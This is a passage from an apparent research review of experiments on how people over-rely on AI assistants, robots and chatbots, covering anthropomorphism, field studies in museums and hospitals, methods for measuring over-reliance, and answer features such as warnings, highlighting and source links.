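No exact replication of the 2016 study seems to have been published. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, promotes evacuation as a standard test of how people respond to robots. His group's *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports a simulation in which people could follow a robot or a crowd heading for a different exit, and most followed the crowd. The same paper describes a physical version with a surprise smoke alarm, in which nearly seventy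 people had taken part by then. The 2016 volunteers had only the robot to follow, whereas people in a busy hospital lobby could also follow each other.

People also keep relying on assistants that have no body. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) measured what people did, rather than how they felt, when text assistants tried to change their beliefs. On the final questions, people who had received no feedback on the advice changed their minds 89% of the time if they had started out unsure, and 44% if they had started out confident. Feedback helped people adjust, but reliance fell to roughly the level of chance, 21%, only when people were very confident to begin with and the feedback showed that the assistant was consistently unhelpful.

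### A robot that contradicts your memory

In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video of a home healthcare robot, a Furhat (a talking robot head with an animated face). In the video, a user comes home from a mindfulness class. The robot says that it is four o'clock and time for some medication, but the user remembers the dose as being due at five. The viewers then imagined being the user and said when they would take the medication.

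In two of the four videos, the robot was sociable. It greeted the user, introduced itself, recalled earlier conversations, showed sympathy and gestured. In the other two, it gave only the necessary information. One robot in each pair was transparent. When the user questioned the time, it explained itself and produced the system's records, which showed that somebody had changed the schedule from a shared family account. The other robot simply stated the time.

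| Version of the robot | Chose the robot's time | Chose the remembered time | Share choosing the robot's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, no explanation | 27 | 13 | 68% |
| Minimal, with explanation | 24 | 18 | 57% |
| Sociable, no explanation | 34 | 9 | 79% |
| Sociable, with explanation | 28 | 13 | 68% |

In total, 113 people chose the robot's time, 53 chose the remembered one and ten chose neither. Wang and colleagues conclude that sociability and transparency made no measurable difference to the decision, and neither effect was statistically significant. But among people who chose one of the two times, 74% of those with the sociable robot chose its time, compared with 62% of those with the minimal robot. With about 83 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 26 percentage points. The study was too small to rule out an effect of sociability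 large enough to matter to a hospital.

Transparency clearly changed whom people blamed for the disagreement. The table shows the most common explanations and how many of the people who gave each one followed the robot.

| Most likely reason for the mismatch | Robot gave no explanation | Robot gave an explanation | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own mistake | 50% | 22% | 55 of 63 (87%) |
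| A fault in the robot or its information | 20% | 19% | 16 of 35 (46%) |
| Somebody else changed the setting | 5% | 35% | 12 of 35 (34%) |
| A clock or time-zone change | 13% | 6% | 10 of 16 (63%) |

Nearly everyone who blamed the user's memory followed the robot, and the explanation made people much less likely to blame it. If blame alone determined the decision, this shift would have cut the share who followed the robot by about 15 points. The share fell by about 10 points, so the explanation may well have changed decisions too, though this could not be confirmed in the sample.

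Wang and colleagues worried most that nearly half of those who suspected a fault still followed the robot, which they call overtrust. That may be too harsh, because the video never revealed which time was right, so we can't tell whether viewers who chose four o'clock accepted a wrong answer. Following a written schedule over a vague memory is often sensible. The memory was also a fictional person's rather than the viewers' own, which probably made it easier for them to give way. Their choices were hypothetical, and their trust ratings did not differ significantly between the four versions. As in the evacuation study, nobody received the same reminder without a robot, for example as a message on a phone.

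### When people notice the mistake

The experiment behind Drexel's headline is about errors that people notice. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, used Pepper, a robot with a head, arms and a wheeled base. The Criminal Law Library Blog's *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes* summarises the design. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours talking and making decisions with Pepper. For half of them, it made eye contact, nodded, gestured and said "uh-huh". For the other half, it stood still and gave comparable replies. It sometimes behaved sensibly and sometimes interrupted, said irrelevant things or made badly reasoned suggestions.

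Errors made the men less willing to accept Pepper's recommendations, whether it moved or not. But activity rose in parts of the brain that deal with uncertainty and other people's intentions only when the expressive robot erred. Oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding, rose while reported trust fell. Writing in Fortune (2026), the researchers interpret this to mean that people see a motionless robot's error as a technical fault and an animated robot's error as bad behaviour.

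This gives the second expectation only partial support. The brain measurements were exploratory, and the sample was 25 men per version. With both robots, errors lowered participants' willingness to accept advice, the measure closest to reliance. The errors were also obvious ones, such as interrupting, and a robot that politely gives last year's benefit rate would be much harder to catch.

Pepper's errors reduced acceptance, but the guide robot's earlier errors did not. This may be because Pepper made its errors in the same sort of conversation in which people later had to judge its advice, whereas the guide robot got lost on the way to a meeting room and people then faced smoke. Some people did question the guide robot when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. A visitor who catches a robot giving the wrong café hours might therefore still trust its directions to the eye clinic.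 This is a guess from two small studies, but it would be cheap to test.

### Photos, names and a friendly tone

Two larger experiments added human features to text advisers, and neither found the effect that designers tend to hope for and critics tend to fear. *More Isn't Always Better*, the source of the typical trial design described earlier, included a second study of panels of three AI advisers. Participants in Japan predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet the partner again. One group saw three plain advisers, and the other saw the same kind of advisers with photographs of faces, human names and a conversational tone. A separate check confirmed that people found the second kind more human-like.

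Every adviser was right on 35 of the 50 cases, so participants saw many natural errors. The table gives RAIR (right advice taken) and RSR (wrong advice resisted). For the panel, the majority's view counts as the advice.

| Task | RAIR, plain panel | RAIR, human-like panel | RSR, plain panel | RSR, human-like panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Reoffending | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
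| Speed dating | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

None of the differences was significant, and neither was any difference in accuracy. People facing the human-like panel gave up slightly fewer of their right answers on two tasks and slightly more on the third. Of the experiments on human likeness discussed here, this one measures the acceptance of wrong advice most directly. But it compared groups of about 30 people whose individual scores varied widely, so it could easily have missed a true difference in RSR of 0.10. The researchers also reused the plain group from their first study and recruited the human-like group afterwards, which is weaker than assigning people to the two groups at random.

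A few people may have felt the difference. On the income task, people who reported more pressure from the human-like panel also switched to its answer more often, and one participant complained that "William" was a bit pushy. The correlation between pressure and switching did not appear in the other two tasks.

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) had a much bigger sample of 1,256 people, who asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The researchers independently varied the chatbot's picture (a man's photograph or a computer), name ("David" or "bot#156") and style (chatty or procedural). The chatty style made the chatbot seem more human by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, and the photograph by 0.20. The name had no effect. The eight combinations explained less than 2% of the variation in how human the chatbot seemed.

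The human-like features had no significant effect on trust in the chatbot's competence or goodwill. With over 600 people on each side of each comparison, the experiment should have detected quite small effects. Reani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that human likeness lowers perceived risk by raising trust, because people who found the chatbot more human also trusted it more. But this is a correlation between two opinions, and people who like chatbots may rate them highly on everything. The randomised comparisons give no evidence that adding a photograph would make a doubtful person trust the chatbot.

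The link between seeming human, seeming competent and seeming safe was stronger among people who said they knew little about finance, which matters for public services. The effect was still slight. Through perceived competence, each extra point of human likeness went with a fall of less than a tenth of a point in perceived risk. The experiment collected only ratings, no recommendation was right or wrong, and nobody had to act on one.

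If any of these cues matters, it is most likely tone. Tone had the largest effect on perceived human likeness in the investment experiment, and Yazan and colleagues found that a warm chatbot with no face or name roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. The panel experiment also used a conversational tone and found no effect, but its participants had already committed to their own answers, unlike those in Yazan's study and most visitors to an information desk.

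An agent that seems more human is not necessarily more believable. In the experiment by Amiot and colleagues, people changed their answers about twice as often for the supposed chatbot as for the supposed human. In the 2026 experiments with persuasive text assistants, a real person giving helpful advice persuaded people less often than an AI of mixed quality. The researchers point out that the human advisers may have known little about the position they had to argue, which complicates the comparison. But if people now expect a machine to know more facts than a person, a very human-like agent could lose some of that authority. *More Isn't Always Better* suggests something like this for the income task, where participants felt more in control of their decisions with the human-like panel.

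### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, until just short of full realism, where liking drops sharply into unease before it recovers. This dip is called the uncanny valley. If it affects trust, a nearly realistic digital receptionist might put people off when a cartoon would not.

Alipour and colleagues searched for all the studies that had looked at this unease together with trust, and kept 53 of 311 records. Many of these studies report that unease reduces trust, and others report no effect. Most showed people still images or described hypothetical situations, and most measured trust by asking about it. They therefore provide a good deal of evidence about first impressions but very little about whether people accept a wrong answer.

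Some studies did not produce the uncanny valley at all, so they cannot show its effects. Testing for it requires several agents that range from artificial to human. Methodologists disagree on whether three levels are enough or five are needed, but they agree that the test must measure unease itself and show a dip in comfort near the human end. Studies of synthetic speech and of realistic avatars in virtual reality found that the most human-like versions did not consistently unsettle people or lower their trust.

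Even if the uncanny valley were well established, it would be a poor safeguard against over-reliance. An agent that makes people uneasy would presumably make them doubt its right answers as well as its wrong ones. That would lower the over-reliance rate and raise the under-reliance rate without changing sensitivity (d′).

Alipour and colleagues describe one experiment that did record whether people took an agent's advice, as well as how much they said they trusted the agent. Philipp Kulms and Stefan Kopp found in 2019 that people reported more trust in an agent that looked more human, but whether they took its advice depended on how good the advice was.

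### Comparing text, voice and body

The cleanest test would give people the same wrong answer as text, as speech and from an embodied agent, and count how many accept it in each case. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this. The closest experiments leave out a channel or measure something else. In one study in the review, Manisha Natarajan and Matthew Gombolay had people take hints from physical or virtual robots in a timed maths quiz. Some robots made mistakes and then apologised, blamed the user or acted indifferent. This design is close to the ideal test, but they measured trust with surveys.

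The evidence on voice concerns how accurate or reliable people think a system is. Michelle Cohn and colleagues varied the wording of a language model's replies and whether people read or heard them. According to Reani and colleagues, people who found the system more human-like thought its information more accurate and worried less about the consequences if it was wrong. *More Isn't Always Better* cites earlier research in which a human voice and confident expressions made an AI seem a more reliable source. Both results fit the first expectation, but neither shows that people accepted more false statements.

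Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a conceptual review without new data, that fluent, responsive language is enough to give people the impression of a mind, just as two dots and a line are enough to suggest a face. If they are right, a plain text chatbot built on a language model already has much of the effect of seeming human before anyone adds a photograph. That would explain why photographs and names add so little. It would also mean that experiments on older, clumsier chatbots may overstate the effect of adding a face today.

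Changing the channel also changes things that have nothing to do with human likeness. Visitors can't reread a spoken answer to check a condition it mentioned. An agent that only speaks can't show links to its sources under the answer, as GOV.UK Chat does. Someone using a robot in a lobby may also have a queue behind them. If a hospital found that people accepted more wrong answers from its robot than from its text kiosk, the missing links might explain the difference better than the robot's face. In that case, the remedy would be to add a screen to the robot.

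## How can over-reliance be measured among real visitors on site?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the questions and often paid people to answer them. A visitor in a hospital lobby asks her own question and faces the consequences if the answer is wrong. Such visitors may accept a larger or smaller share of wrong answers than laboratory participants do, and the only way to find out is to measure it on site.

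### Why laboratory figures may not carry over

Yazan and colleagues recruited paid adults online, about half of whom used chatbots every day. Museums also serve children, and hospitals serve many people in their eighties. Online panels reach few people in either group, so results from these panels can't show whether a ten-year-old or an 85-year-old would accept more or fewer wrong answers.

Online participants also have very little to lose. The Next Web reports that in the experiments on saying "I don't know", paying people for right answers raised their accuracy with AI only from 9% to 16%. A few cents may be too little to make anyone careful. A parent who could lose thousands of pounds in childcare support would probably check more, but only if something made her suspect the answer.

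Crowds affect who uses an agent. *Conversations with Andrea* (Heisler and Becker-Asano, 2025) describes six days in 2023 when a very human-like robot called Andrea talked to visitors at the Mercedes-Benz Museum in Germany. Of the 44 people interviewed, 14 had not spoken to the robot, and seven of those said there were too many people around it. Visitors who use an agent while others wait may hurry and not check its answers, though the interviews did not cover this.

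Visitors also come with companions. Müller, Jeschke and Richert (2025), in *Are We Generalizing from the Exception?*, studied 188 visitors to the Deutsches Museum Bonn, a science and technology museum, who talked to a Furhat robot head or a realistic on-screen character. Most groups were pairs, and the largest had five people. A visitor who remembers a sign that contradicts the agent can stop a companion from following a wrong answer. If the wrong answer misleads both of them, researchers must decide whether to count one case of over-reliance or two.

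The institution behind an assistant may also affect how much visitors rely on it. Kim and colleagues called their invented assistant "AI system A", while a robot in a hospital lobby carries the hospital's name. The research on GOV.UK's crown logo suggests that a trusted name makes people less likely to question an answer. Schaefer, in *Have you seen your visitors use AI?*, reports a small survey by his company, Musa Guide, in which 61% of museum visitors trusted the museum more than the AI and only 27% had double-checked the AI's answer. The post gives no sample size, the figures are self-reported, and they don't show what happens when the museum runs the AI.

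Finally, some visitors want to test the robot's answers, as five of the people who talked to Andrea did. Visitors who ask a robot questions they can already answer aren't relying on it, so a field study that counts them as sceptics will underestimate over-reliance.

A queue and a trusted name probably make visitors more likely to accept wrong answers, while real stakes and an attentive companion probably make them less likely to. No experiment shows which effects are stronger. Comparisons between two designs may carry over to real sites better than the acceptance rates themselves, although a queue could cancel the benefit of a design that depends on careful reading.

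### What field studies of embodied agents recorded

Four evaluations come close to the conditions of a public service, but none recorded whether visitors accepted wrong answers. Wagner, Brown and colleagues tested Ilse, an animated character on a television screen, for Ohio State University in 2021 (*The Impact of a Conversational Agent Avatar*). Garello, Cocchella and colleagues used a robot running on a large language model to guide people around a maritime museum in Genoa (*One Robot, Many Minds*, 2025). Chojnowski, Kirschbaum and colleagues compared a virtual museum agent that gestured with one that didn't (*Exploring the Role of Co-Speech Gestures*, 2026). Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues tested a hospital robot in Paris before and after they gave it a language model (*Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot*).

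| Study | Sample | Measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner and colleagues, science museum in Columbus, Ohio | 118 visitors aged 5 to 56 | Quality of each reply; surveys before and after | 40% of replies were of high quality and 15% of low quality; visitors who got better replies gave higher ratings |
| Garello and colleagues, maritime museum in Genoa | 34 paid adults from mailing lists | Questionnaires only, including trust in the robot's information | Younger people liked the robot more when they met it unexpectedly; trust in its information did not differ significantly |
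| Chojnowski and colleagues, museum | Museum visitors; the abstract gives no number | Conversational turns in the logs; visitors' views | No significant difference in turns |
| Blavette and colleagues, geriatric day hospital in Paris | 28 patients aged 67 to 93, ten in one wave and 18 in the other | 130 filmed exchanges; questionnaires | Successful exchanges rose from 25% to 74.5% |

The Ohio evaluation came closest to what a measure of over-reliance needs. Two coders rated Ilse's replies, and an ID number linked each conversation to that visitor's survey. The researchers therefore knew which visitors had received bad replies, and could have asked them what they believed or did next. But Ilse predated today's generative models and could not invent an answer, and its low-quality replies were completely off the subject, which is easy to notice. A research assistant also stood by with cue cards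 and suggested questions, and 67 of the 118 participants were under 18. The visitors' approval may look a little stronger than it was, because Wagner and colleagues treated 2 as the neutral point of a scale from 1 to 4, whose midpoint is 2.5.

In Genoa, the researchers first let the robot approach passers-by. Many were tired after a long visit, they spoke many languages, and the researchers got only spontaneous remarks. They then recruited and paid 34 Italian speakers, told half of them about the robot in advance, and had each follow it through at least two areas of the exhibition. On a scale that covered the accuracy of the robot's explanations, trust averaged 5.6 out of 7 among people who expected the robot and 5.2 among those who didn't. The researchers don't report checking how many explanations were right, so we can't tell whether that trust was warranted. They acknowledge that self-reports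 can introduce bias and recommend adding measures of behaviour. The finding about age is also uncertain, because they tested many outcomes on only 34 people.

The gesture study used system logs to count turns, but a visitor who asks four questions may be absorbed or may be trying to correct a mistake she has caught. Some visitors found the gestures engaging and others found them uncanny, while slow replies, verbal errors and poor answers caused dissatisfaction with both versions. Researchers could learn much more from the logs of such agents. *Human-like Nonverbal Behavior with MetaHumans in Real-World Interaction Studies* (Chojnowski, Eberhard and colleagues, 2025) describes a virtual agent that ran for three weeks at the Deutsches Museum Bonn. It answered familiar questions from a store of prepared replies and passed the rest to a language model, and the two frequently contradicted each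 other. Each contradiction points to a probable error that researchers did not have to plant.

The hospital coders counted four faults as errors: the robot did not understand, gave an unrelated or inappropriate reply, broke off mid-sentence or had a technical failure. They had no category for a fluent, relevant reply that was false, so they could have recorded an error-free success even if the robot had confidently sent a patient down the wrong corridor. Language models are prone to this kind of mistake. The rise to 74.5% is therefore evidence that the robot became easier to talk to, but much weaker evidence that its answers were correct.

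Blavette and colleagues also caution that the two waves involved different people, and that the questions patients asked may have differed. They made other technical changes between the waves. The sessions took place in a quiet room with a researcher present, rather than in a noisy lobby. When an exchange broke down, some patients blamed themselves, asking whether they were speaking loudly enough or whether their mask was the problem. In the medication experiment by Wang and colleagues, nearly everyone who blamed the user's memory followed the robot. Patients who blame themselves for a strange reply may likewise be slow to question it.

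### Set tasks with planted errors

A museum or hospital can compare two designs by running a small experiment in its own building with visitors who agree to take part.

1. Staff invite visitors at the entrance. They explain that the study tests an information agent, that the agent will sometimes be wrong, and that they will reveal the details afterwards. They leave people on their way to an appointment alone.
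2. The researchers write a few tasks that visitors can check in the building, such as finding the oldest ship model or the café's closing time. For each they prepare a wrong answer that costs at most a short walk. They avoid health, money, safety and step-free routes.
3. A computer randomly assigns each visitor to one of the two designs and picks one task on which the agent will be wrong.
4. An observer records where the visitor goes or what she writes down, and whether she checks on the way.
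5. As soon as she has acted on the planted error or rejected it, a staff member gives her the right answer and offers to delete her data. The session ends there, because someone who has just learned of one error will be warier about the next.

The over-reliance rate is the share of visitors who act on the planted error. Visitors' decisions on the earlier tasks give the under-reliance rate. A comparison group does the same tasks with only the map and the signs.

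This method gives the clearest evidence about cause, but it keeps some of the artificiality of a laboratory study. Volunteers may be more curious or patient than visitors who walk past. They know that someone is watching, and they have heard that the agent can be wrong, which probably makes them more careful than usual. Some may instead follow the agent because they think the museum wants them to. The stakes are also artificial, since participants have no real need to find the oldest ship model.

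The ethical problem is deception. Visitors agree to a study in which some answers are wrong, but they don't know which ones, so their consent is only partial. Museums have a particular reason for unease because, as Engstrøm and Løvlie (2025) point out in *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material*, misinformation runs counter to their core mission of educating the public. Staff must correct the error for the visitor and her companions before they leave.

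### An audit of real conversations

Researchers can avoid planting errors by looking for the ones an agent already makes and asking the people who received them what they did.

1. A notice explains the study, and visitors press a button to agree and start the agent. The agents in Bonn stayed idle until visitors pressed such a buzzer. The system then gives each conversation its own code. Andrea's operators had to reset the conversation by hand and did not always do so, which left the logs without a reliable way to separate one visitor from the next.
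2. Staff ask a random sample of visitors for permission to question them later, at the exit or by phone, once they have had time to act.
3. An interviewer who doesn't know whether the answer was right asks what the visitor wanted to know, what the agent told her, what she did next and whether she looked or asked anywhere else.
4. Two experts who don't know what she did compare each reply with the official information for that day. They mark it as right, wrong, missing a condition that mattered, or free of factual claims. A third expert settles disagreements.
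5. The researchers calculate the over-reliance and under-reliance rates from these records.
6. Staff contact everyone whose wrong answer could still cause harm.

The museum can compare two designs by alternating them. Müller and colleagues could not fully randomise visitors, so they balanced the two versions across weekdays, weekends and holidays.

An audit covers real questions with real consequences, but it depends on who agrees to talk and what they remember. Visitors can misreport even simple facts. In Bonn, some wrongly reported being alone or in a group, and the researchers corrected their answers using observers' notes on how many people were talking to the agent. Asking visitors what they did is still safer than asking whether they noticed a mistake, because people who never discovered an error can't report it.

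Asking a visitor whether she would use the agent again would tell researchers little about over-reliance. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Google, followed 51 daily chatbot users through diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. Among people who felt that AI made them more capable, even consequential errors did little to change how they used it. One medical student noticed only after a long exchange that a chatbot had invented a key figure in its investment advice. He laughed it off and said he had never trusted it. Occasional visitors to a hospital kiosk may react differently from these daily users.

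The audit also can't show what visitors would have done without the agent, which matters because natural errors tend to fall on harder questions.

Conversations may include details of illness or debt, so the researchers should store as little as possible and delete it early. It is harder to decide what to do when an expert spots a wrong answer while the visitor is still in the building. Correcting it at once may stop the visitor from acting on it, which is the behavior the study is meant to measure, but waiting may make the visitor miss an appointment. The researchers should correct anything urgent immediately and report those cases separately. The measured rate of over-reliance then covers only errors that could wait, and the study's report should say so.

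### Observation of checking

A lighter method records whether people check answers before acting on them. The researchers decide in advance what counts as a check, such as opening a source on the screen, reading a sign, searching on a phone or asking staff. The agent has to give visitors a source to check, so a robot that only speaks needs a screen or a printed slip to show it.

1. Software logs each source that a visitor opens.
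2. An observer with a tally sheet notes the other checks within view for a fixed time, perhaps five minutes after the answer.
3. Staff at the information desk note each visitor who asks them to confirm something the agent told her.
4. Experts mark the answers as they do in the audit, and the researchers compare how often people checked the right ones and the wrong ones.

If visitors check wrong answers more often than right ones, they are probably noticing signs of error. The warm-chatbot experiment by Yazan and colleagues gives little reason to expect this, because participants opened websites no more often when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

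Whether visitors check the agent's answers is only indirect evidence of over-reliance. A visitor who opens the source may misread it and accept the wrong answer, while one who checks nothing may have ignored the agent. Observers also miss anything people look up once they are out of sight. If visitors notice the observer, some will check more than they normally would.

This method involves watching people in a public place, though it doesn't mislead anyone on purpose. Posting a notice at the entrance and not filming or recording names would keep the intrusion small. Observers should leave out children whose parents haven't agreed. Information-desk staff should know that the study counts visitors' questions and doesn't rate the staff's answers. Here too, an observer who sees someone set off with a wrong answer that matters has to step in.

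### May a live public service plant errors at all?

Planting errors in the live service would remove most of the artificial conditions of the task study, because visitors would ask their own questions and nobody would warn them. The argument for this is that an agent that is wrong one time in ten already misleads people, so a few more harmless mistakes could be acceptable as a way to learn how to protect everyone else.

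That argument fails for visitors who haven't agreed to take part. They came for a correct answer, and they can't withdraw from a study they don't know about. The researchers also can't be sure that an error is harmless, because they don't know who is asking. A needless trip to the third floor is a nuisance for most people but serious for someone with heart failure or a scan in five minutes. Some visitors will leave before anyone can correct the mistake, and others will pass it on. Some users of GOV.UK's chatbot believed that GOV.UK had a duty of care towards them, and a public body that planted errors would be abusing that belief.

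A live public service should not plant errors in its answers to unsuspecting visitors. It can instead set up a separate test kiosk, with a clear sign saying that some answers are deliberately wrong and directing anyone with a real question to the desk. It can also compare two versions of the live agent, if it has no reason to think one gives worse answers, and count the errors that occur naturally.

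### How many answers a comparison needs

The price of relying on natural errors is a much larger study. Suppose a museum hopes that a new design will cut the over-reliance rate from 60% to 40%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (80% power), and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference if the two designs are really the same (a two-sided 5% test). The usual formula for the number of wrong answers needed per design is

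n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ (0.60 − 0.40)² ≈ 95

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If the agent naturally gets 10% of its answers wrong, collecting 95 wrong answers takes about 950 answered questions per design, or 1,900 for both. This assumes that each visitor asks one question, so every wrong answer goes to a different person, and that the researchers learn what each of those people did.

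Smaller improvements and more accurate agents raise the numbers quickly:

| Fall in the over-reliance rate | Wrong answers per design | Questions per design if 10% of answers are wrong | Questions per design if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 30% | 40 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 60% to 40% | 95 | 950 | 4,750 |
| 60% to 50% | 385 | 3,850 | 19,250 |

Visitors often ask more than one question, and a person who accepts one wrong answer is more likely to accept the next. If each visitor received two wrong answers and the correlation between the two decisions were 0.5, the museum would need about 143 wrong answers per design instead of 95, but it would need only 72 visitors to collect them.

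Many remarks also don't count as factual questions. Only 532 of the 1,461 things people said to Ilse were about the museum, the university, the lab or linguistics, and the largest group of the rest were questions about Ilse. At that rate, collecting 950 factual questions would take about 2,600 remarks. Andrea received 4,436 requests in six days, so a popular robot can reach that number quickly, although small talk and personal questions were the most common requests there too.

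Following up with visitors takes longer than collecting their questions. Researchers at the Mercedes-Benz Museum completed 44 interviews in six days. At that pace, interviewing 950 randomly chosen visitors to find 95 who had received a wrong answer would take about 130 days per design. The task study needs only 95 visitors per design because every visitor meets a planted error, which is why researchers are tempted to plant errors.

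An audit can close much of the gap if experts mark answers while visitors are still in the building. A computer could then send the interviewer to the 95 people with wrong answers and 95 others with right ones, without revealing whose answers were wrong. At the same pace, these 190 interviews would take about 26 days per design, or less if the interviews were shorter.

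## Which answer features reduce over-reliance without making people reject right answers?

Researchers have tested several answer features that a museum could compare among its visitors, such as source links, warnings and coloured highlights. A good feature leads people to accept fewer wrong answers without making them accept fewer right ones.

Suppose a hospital kiosk gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and visitors accept 60 of the wrong answers and 810 of the right ones. A feature that lowers acceptance of only the wrong answers by ten percentage points would stop ten visitors from acting on an error. A feature that lowers acceptance of all answers by ten points would stop the same number, but it would also lead 90 visitors to reject a right answer.

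### Warnings, highlighted words and missing answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three features in one randomised experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. The experiment used the judge-advisor design, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o (the version of August 2024). About half of the advice was bad. One group saw plain advice with a short explanation, and the other three saw it with a change:

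- **Warning.** Each reply ended with a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
- **Highlighting.** Red or pink marked the words to which the model had given a low probability as it wrote them.
- **Missing answer.** The reply argued for an option without naming it, or left out the last step of the calculation.

The table gives the results for the logic questions when the advice differed from the person's first answer. The second row includes people who swapped one wrong answer for another, whom the usual RSR formula leaves out. The d′ values follow from the first two rows.

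| | Plain advice | Warning | Highlighting | Missing answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

Highlighting and the missing answer significantly lowered acceptance of wrong advice. They probably lowered acceptance of right advice too, although those drops could be due to chance. If visitors reacted the same way to an agent that is right nine times in ten, highlighting would prevent 18 accepted errors in 1,000 answers but cause 126 rejections of right answers. That is worthwhile only if accepting an error is at least seven times as bad as rejecting a right answer. The missing answer would prevent 19 accepted errors and cause 72 rejections, so accepting an error would have to be about four times as bad.

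The warning moved both rows in the right direction, and Bo and colleagues call it the only feature that improved appropriate reliance, but the evidence is thin. They divided the acceptance of right advice by the acceptance of wrong advice and made twelve comparisons of this ratio with the plain group's, across features, tasks and ways of scoring the estimates. Only one was significant, at p = .04, and they did not correct for the number of tests. They had also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so a reminder to verify could only make people think again, whereas a visitor with a phone or an information desk nearby could check the answer.

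Warnings may also lose their effect as people get used to them. Bo and colleagues expect warnings to work best for new or occasional users, who would include most visitors to a public service. Placing the warning beside each answer would also help, since the Government Digital Service found that a warning on the start page of GOV.UK Chat did not work well enough.

None of the features improved judgement on the jars. For one of their measures in that task, the researchers counted a person as relying on the advice if she moved more than halfway from her first estimate towards it. When the final sum was left out, people accepted helpful and harmful advice equally often, at 45%, down from 80% for helpful advice and 61% for harmful advice. Many probably didn't bother to finish the calculation.

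Participants rated their confidence from one to five before and after the advice. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they had followed bad advice or rejected good advice than when they had decided correctly. Highlighting was the only version in which this difference was significant on its own, even though it was meant to signal doubt. With the warning, however, people who followed the AI gained less confidence when it was wrong than when it was right.

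The warning took people hardly any extra time. Highlighting took significantly more, and for the jars, leaving out the answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to the question. All three features made the advice seem less helpful, but only highlighting made it seem significantly less accurate.

### Explanations, source links and contradictions

Most chatbots already explain their answers, and many add links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of both features with 308 people. Each person answered eight tricky yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The replies came from the summer 2024 versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, and half were wrong.

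| | Answer only | With explanation | With source links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The values are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so the wrong answers looked more plausible than the right ones.

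Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The rise was larger for right answers, but the researchers report no significant difference. Earlier experiments with simpler AI systems often found the same, so the older result held even with the much more fluent explanations of 2024. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, describes five earlier experiments with 731 people that suggest a reason. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task alone. A visitor can't check an explanation of a benefit rule just by reading it unless she already knows the rule.

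Source links did better, lowering acceptance of wrong answers by ten points and raising acceptance of right ones by six when the answers had no explanation. Chatbots explain their answers by default, so the fairer comparison for a public service is between explanations with and without links. Adding links to an explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about six points and barely changed acceptance of right ones. Links therefore come closest to reducing over-reliance without making people reject right answers, but more than three-quarters of people still accepted the wrong answers.

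One reason is that few people opened the links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one, and only 45 clicked in all four tasks that had them. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Clicking seems to help, though people who click may already be more careful. Most people who clicked still answered wrongly, although the linked pages were mostly accurate and relevant.

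Some participants took the presence of links as a sign of quality. On questions the AI got wrong, links raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of seven, although two-thirds of those answers were wrong. Links also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. A hospital that adds links to its kiosk should therefore expect some visitors to be more confident in wrong answers.

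Contradictions within a reply gave people another clue that it was wrong. In three of the 12 wrong replies with explanations, the details disproved the answer. The reply about Brazil said "yes" and then put its population at about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of these self-contradicting replies, compared with 83.3% of the wrong replies that were consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest pointing out such contradictions to users. Their result supports this less than it seems to, because it depends on three questions that may have differed in other ways. None of the right replies contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show how many right answers people would reject because of a harmless mistake in the details.

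### Colour highlighting that matched the errors

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) got much better results from highlighting than Bo and colleagues did. In their first experiment, in spring 2023, 90 people chose five times between two cars, looking for the one with more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences.

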